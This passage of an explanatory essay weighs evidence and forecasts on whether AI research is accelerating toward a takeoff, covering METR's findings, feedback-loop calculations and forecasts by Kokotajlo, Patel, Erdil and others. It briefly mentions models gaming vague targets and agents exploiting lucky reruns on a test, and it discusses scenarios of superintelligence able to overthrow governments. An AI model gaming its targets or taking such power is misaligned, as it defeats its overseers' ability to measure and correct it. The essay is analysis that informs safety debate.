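It is much weaker evidence that research could accelerate all the way to a takeoff without strong memory. The agents at Anthropic and OpenAI work alongside people who do learn on the job. Those people remember which experiments failed last spring and why the team gave up on a promising method, and they pass this on when they write instructions or review results. As the agents take over more of the work, they will have fewer people's memories to rely on, so going from 26% of the research to all of it could be harder than reaching 26% was.

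Memory in the weak sense was improving during the same period. Agents got better at taking notes and summarising long sessions, and GPT-6 Astra did much better in the ARC-AGI-3 games when it kept its earlier reasoning. An agent could hardly do hours of research without some way to keep track of its work. Better context management may therefore have caused part of the acceleration, but METR did not publish separate figures for each stage of model training, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how large that part was. If it was large, the record would support a gradual version of the memory argument, in which each modest improvement in memory speeds up research a little more.

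Group learning can also make up for some of what individual agents forget, because Anthropic releases new models every few months and can train each one to avoid the last one's faults. That may be enough to keep research accelerating for some time.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, accepts that AI is helping to improve AI. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also saw no sign of acceleration.

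He published this in September, more than a month before METR's study. METR's figures contradict him on acceleration, at least for Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks, unless the true value is near the bottom of the range. His main claim could still be right, because AI can double the pace of research even if the loop can't sustain itself.

A simple feedback calculation, which is not Naam's own, helps to compare the two. Some progress comes from outside the loop, for example from more chips and staff. Suppose each unit of progress makes AI enough better at research to bring about a further *g* units. Those bring about *g*² more, and so on:

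total progress = 1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *g*)

The loop sustains itself once *g* reaches 1, where the sum no longer has a limit. If the loop has to be 5 to 10 times stronger to reach that point, *g* is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI speeds up progress by only 11% to 25%.

METR's figures imply a stronger loop. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the other 20% alone would have raised the pace from 1 to 1.18. AI therefore multiplied progress by 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.61, which requires a *g* of 0.38. The table repeats the calculation for METR's other results.

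| Pace compared with the earlier period | Pace without AI's contribution | Multiplied by AI | Implied *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 0.07 |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.30 | 0.23 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.61 | 0.38 |
| 2.9 | 1.38 | 2.10 | 0.52 |

On METR's central estimate, the loop is two to four times as strong as Naam thinks, but it would still have to become about 2.6 times stronger to sustain itself. Even on the highest estimate, it has only about half the necessary strength. So Naam seems too pessimistic about how much AI already contributes, but right that the loop was not sustaining itself in 2026.

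This calculation is crude because it relies on METR's guess of 80% and assumes that AI contributed nothing in the earlier period and that progress has already settled at its new pace. It also describes the loop at a time when Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research. If *g* rose in proportion to that share, it would pass 1 well before AI did all the research. But AI may help least with the remaining research, and Naam doubts that even full automation would produce a runaway explosion.

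### Work that nobody can grade automatically

Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that developers now train models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and that assessments like METR's tend to rely on the same kind of problem. Higher scores therefore needn't mean that models are getting better at the other things self-improvement requires. He also expects agents that all come from the same training to settle on the same ideas if nobody redirects them, and compares this to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker until there is only noise.

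Salvaggio points out that the two rejected papers by Kirgis and colleagues' agents support this, and METR's newest tests support it too. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

But whether a program can check the answer explains only part of the record, since OpenAI's agents still fail at most complex tasks involving inference code, which is fairly easy to test. Laboratories also aren't closed systems like the microphone and loudspeaker, because their researchers keep bringing in new ideas and stopping work that leads nowhere. Agents can speed up the parts of research that are easy to check while people do the rest, and this is probably much of what has happened at Anthropic. Salvaggio's objection would become more serious if people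 did less of the research.

In November, Naam (2026) returned to the difference between tests and real work in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, AI's performance on real work at OpenAI would be about 20 months behind the extrapolation.

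A constant delay of 20 months would postpone a takeoff without slowing it. More importantly, Naam claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, and the extrapolations convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons that METR has not measured directly. Still, if the gap keeps growing, benchmark results will increasingly exaggerate how close AI is to doing research by itself.

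Poor memory may explain part of the gap between how agents perform on self-contained tasks and on real work. METR notes that most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with a project, which its tasks leave out. An agent that could solve a self-contained version of a problem might fail at the real one because it doesn't know how the team's code fits together. If this is common, continual learning could improve performance on real work quite suddenly, at least on tasks where research judgement isn't the main difficulty.

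## Forecasts of which ability comes first and how fast growth follows

Forecasters who expect a takeoff mostly agree that AI will learn on the job at some point, but they disagree about whether that will happen before or after AI takes over AI research. Some expect automated researchers to arrive first and then invent strong memory. Others expect memory first, with growth following as learning agents spread through the economy. Partial memory and the other missing abilities could also improve together over many years. The order affects how long a takeoff would last and who would see it coming.

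### Research first, then memory

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's scenario, developers retrain their model monthly, then weekly and eventually daily as a stopgap until early 2027. Partway through that year, AI is doing enough of the research to speed it up, and a more principled method emerges that learns more like people do. Strong memory is therefore a result of the takeoff in this scenario.

In his reply to Patel's June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Kokotajlo pointed out that they agreed on most of the dates. Both thought AI might be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by about 2028. But Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as humans do by 2032, while Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028. They differed because Kokotajlo expected AI to automate coding first. He thought research would then speed up so much that an invention otherwise expected in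 2032 would arrive later in the same year that coding was automated.

In his reply to the essay, Greenblatt also expected AI research to be fully automated before any AI could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people. But his median date for dramatic change was then about 2032, so people can agree on the order and still differ by years on the timing.

### Can a system that learns worse than a child invent the method?

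In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel doubted that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could find an algorithm that people have sought for most of a century. He also thought the laboratories' spending was evidence against automated researchers arriving before AI can learn that way, because a company that expected to automate its researchers soon would have little reason to train its models to make PowerPoint slides.

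A reader answered that the automated researchers would only have to speed up ordinary research. Suppose strong memory is ten years away at today's pace. At double the pace, it takes five years. If the pace starts at today's level and doubles every year, the first year brings about 1.4 years' worth of research, the second 2.9 and the third 5.8, which makes ten years' worth in three. In general:

time needed = log₂(1 + 0.69 × years of research remaining at today's pace)

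| Research remaining, at today's pace | Time at double the pace | Time if the pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years | 5 years | 3.0 years |
| 15 years | 7.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 20 years | 10 years | 3.9 years |

If the pace of research keeps doubling, strong memory that is 20 years away at today's pace would arrive only 11 months later than if it were 10 years away. If the pace doubles once and then stays constant, the difference is five years. So the answer to Patel depends much more on whether research keeps accelerating than on how hard memory is. The reader's guess that 5 to 15 years might shrink to between one and three requires research to average five times today's pace.

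Sustaining a doubled pace of AI progress would take far more research labour, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress also comes from bigger training runs, so software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and chips matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

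In the example above, research runs at eight times today's pace by the end of the third year. Under Cotra's square rule, that takes about 64 times today's effective labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Such an increase is conceivable if AI does all the work and copies are cheap to run, but it is well beyond anything the companies have reported.

Memory research also has its own delay, because showing that an agent learns like a good employee requires seeing how it performs after six months in a job. If researchers needed four such trials in a row, the trials would take two years, however fast the rest of the research went. Researchers could avoid this wait only by finding a short test that reliably predicts the result of the long one.

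### Why Patel changed his forecast

By November 2026, Patel had accepted the order he once found implausible. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In his November essay, he expects it by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. He thinks AI will match the best human researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. His forecast changed more than the move from 2032 to 2030 suggests, because the 2032 date was for an AI that could learn a job as well as a person, while the 2030 date is for one at least as good as the best experts in every field.

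Patel's main reason is how quickly models improved at mathematics. In 2023 they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. A mathematical proof either works or doesn't, and he thinks AI research is similar because laboratories can measure whether a new training recipe produces a better model.

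Toby Ord has observed that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and argues that AI research needs them even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, not just work through a long list of conjectures, while AI companies mainly want models that work better, whether or not anyone understands why.

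Patel illustrates this with the Transformer design, which researchers published in 2017. Sholto Douglas thinks they could have invented it two years earlier, because others had already identified the key idea, a mechanism called attention. A tireless system that tried combinations of known ideas might have found it sooner. But Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) argues that breakthroughs like the Transformer show their benefits only at large scale, so automated researchers with small budgets for experiments could try the right combination and see no benefit.

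Patel answered several critics later in November. One critic, who used AI every day at work and saw nothing like what Patel described, had asked whether Patel had a real job in which he did the same. Patel agreed that AI was still worse than people at almost everything, but argued that narrow progress in AI research leads to broad progress elsewhere. GPT-6 is also uneven, but it does nearly everything far better than GPT-3. He expects automated research to produce that much progress in a single year, after which AI would be generally capable, as people are.

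Another critic, Cindy Wu, argued that the hard part of building AGI, and most of the work, is turning vague goals into targets that a model can't game. Patel replied that good targets exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters a new video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Improvements found on one target also tend to carry over to others. For example, researchers designed the Transformer for translation, but it also worked for images.

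Wu had also said that progress depends on data, which somebody has to create. Patel cited a study he had funded, in which the Princeton student Jerry Han examined public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Data explained more of the improvement than design did. But most of the better data came from improved methods of filtering text and generating it artificially, work that AI researchers can do without being experts in anything else.

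This is a good reply for pretraining but a weaker one for the later stages. Patel had noted a year earlier that companies were spending billions of dollars on doctors and other specialists to write questions and model answers for those stages. Having a measurable target doesn't guarantee progress either, as the agents' lucky reruns in Epoch AI's invention test showed. None of Patel's targets measures six months of learning in a job. Mastering a new game in an afternoon comes closest, but an AI could become very good at that and still be a poor video editor.

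### A takeoff that begins inside a laboratory

If research comes first, most forecasts of the takeoff's length are between one and two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measures the takeoff from when AI can do all of a company's coding to superintelligence. Kokotajlo's median was about one year and Lifland's about two. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the present acceleration compounds. All of these would be moderate takeoffs on Bostrom's scale, but a year is very little time to pass a law or negotiate a treaty.

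METR's study of Anthropic led many forecasters to shorten their timelines. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, responded within days with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would choose it, with no human researchers, over the world's best human team working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

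They reached this result in several ways. If the recent rate of progress continues without accelerating, the superhuman researcher arrives by the end of 2027. Extending the speed-up that staff report gives a date of mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate of AI's contribution, gives a median of February 2027. Several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so they are not fully independent.

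Others reacted similarly but more cautiously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gives a little under a 50% chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027, and thinks some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline when it is only a possibility. Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff in a 2018 essay, now gives a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. Patel's summary of that forecast appears in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

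The first signs of such a takeoff would appear in a laboratory's internal figures, such as how fast its unreleased models improve and how much of its research AI leads. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research in February 2026 and 26% in August. Outsiders learn these figures when a company chooses or is required to publish them. In a securities filing in November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI helped much. Cotra thinks the company had already met that threshold. Forethought's researchers argue for publishing more of this kind of data, which Anthropic largely removed from METR's report.

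If the abilities arrive in this order, an AI that learns on the job would be a poor early warning of a takeoff, because it would appear only after research had sped up. Anyone waiting for an AI that could replace Patel's video editor might not see one until most of the takeoff was over.

### Memory first, then growth through deployment

Patel was the best-known forecaster to expect memory first, so his change of mind leaves that view with fewer prominent supporters. Sutton and Javed still work on memory directly. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting what it knows. They consider artificial training data a big mistake. If they are right, automated researchers in a data centre couldn't finish the work without agents that learn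 outside it. This is a reason to work on memory first, not a forecast of how fast growth would follow.

Nobody seems to have carefully estimated how long this takeoff would last. Patel forecasts that human-level learning would come five to ten years after the first real products, which implies that the process would take most of a decade. The last part could be much quicker, although agents would still have to wait for the results of long projects.

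Customers would notice first. The invoice agent might ask the clerk for help forty times in its first month and twice in its twelfth, and companies would begin to value an agent with a year's experience more than a new copy. Revenue and hiring would change soon afterwards, so governments could have years of warning from ordinary business statistics without relying on a laboratory to publish its internal figures.

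The acceleration at Anthropic makes this order less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the acceleration stalls because agents can't develop research judgement without long experience, memory would still have to come before a takeoff.

A company that starts retraining its model every week on data from real work would fit both *AI 2027* and Patel's earlier forecast. To tell which forecast it matched, outsiders would need to know whether the company's research had sped up before its agents began to learn from their jobs.

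### Gradual progress on several abilities

The slowest forecasts include no decisive invention. In a September interview, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three AI researchers for the most likely technical reason the world might still lack superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge answered that models might keep mastering every benchmark without generalising well to real work, while continual learning stayed unsolved. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, agreed and described a cycle that might keep repeating, in which a new model amazes people, who call it AGI, but starts to feel dumb after about a month. In this cycle, each model catches up with people in some areas, but weaknesses such as poor judgement and an inability to check its own work hold back its other abilities.

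Patel had asked them to explain a disappointing outcome, so their answers describe what slow progress would look like without predicting it. Millidge thought his own scenario unlikely. Lambert comes closer to predicting slow progress. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he thinks models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large clusters of chips. He argues that this will make experiments far easier but won't make the models dramatically different in nature.

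Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has given the clearest dates. Patel interviewed him and Kokotajlo in late November and published the conversation as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

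Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether a software intelligence explosion could last long enough to matter. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably automate all of AI research in 2027, and that weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data will then "melt away relatively quickly".

Erdil's stated reason is that he doubts the research-first order, but that doubt alone would fit memory first equally well. An earlier Dwarkesh Podcast interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu gives more reason to place him here. One of the two compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when agriculture, transport, law, finance and cities all changed together and extra horsepower was only one part of the change. He says very smart AI systems will likewise be one part among many. This comparison is more about changes across the economy than abilities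 inside an agent, so it only partly supports placing Erdil here. Erdil also gives a one-in-five chance of an explosion within about two years, so he hardly excludes the faster path.

A model published in October supports Erdil's uncertainty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes two ways AI can speed up research, by becoming able to do more of the tasks or by using less computing power on the tasks it already handles. A self-sustaining software explosion requires fast enough progress on both, and neither can make up for the other. Progress on new tasks has probably been fast enough, but progress on efficiency is at about the minimum needed. The explosion happened in 49% of simulations. That is well above Erdil's 20%, but the simulations didn't require the explosion to happen by 2029.

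Gradual progress might slow further after 2030. Patel noted in 2025 that the computing used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and that supplies of chips, electricity and money can't support this growth for much longer. Later progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, so he expected the yearly chance of reaching AGI to drop sharply if it hadn't been reached by 2030.

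A path like Erdil's would last more than a decade and be visible in office work, factories and homes. People would have plenty of time to prepare, but Schulman's cycle suggests they might not use it, because after several models that each seemed like AGI for a month, the public might ignore a real AGI.

### How well have forecasters done?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. He found that superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still predicted progress that was too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading "six months" from them as six to 18 months. The table lists some of the forecasts that missed.

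| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

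Todd's own forecasts were more bullish than most. The biggest miss came from more than 1,000 published AI researchers. In December 2024, their median answer was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054, but it did so in less than two years.

In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd blames his errors mainly on this uncertainty. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also hadn't appreciated that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. The misses are therefore less independent than a long list suggests, because many people made the same wrong guess about one trend and it led to errors on each benchmark.

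Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen fairly compelling arguments that AI would by then be completing eight-hour software tasks half the time. Progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. *AI 2027* was also too fast overall. Its forecasters first estimated that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to 75%. Todd cites a range of 70–90%, which makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. Its revenue figures, however, were too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

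Kokotajlo is a careful forecaster, and his dates have still moved considerably, both earlier and later. In this table, an "automated coder" is AI that a company would rather keep than all its software engineers.

| When Kokotajlo gave the forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| While writing *AI 2027* | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| June 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
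| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mostly to faster progress in coding. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasters had hardly changed their dates and felt somewhat more confident. METR published its study less than three months later. Even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one they now think AI has caused. They don't yet know why the model was wrong, which is a good reason to allow wide margins on both sides of its new dates.

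Todd's review is good evidence against dismissing a forecast just because it sounds too fast, but it is much weaker evidence about takeoff. The forecasts he scored concern benchmarks, revenue and the use of AI at work. None of them tests whether an agent improves over months in a job or whether AI research can keep accelerating without more people and chips. Most forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. So AI has improved quickly on tests while the economy has changed little. We would expect this if a takeoff began inside a laboratory, but also if test scores exaggerate what AI can do in real work.

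No forecast of takeoff speed has been tested yet, but the next year should begin to show which side is more accurate. For 2027, Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence, while Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
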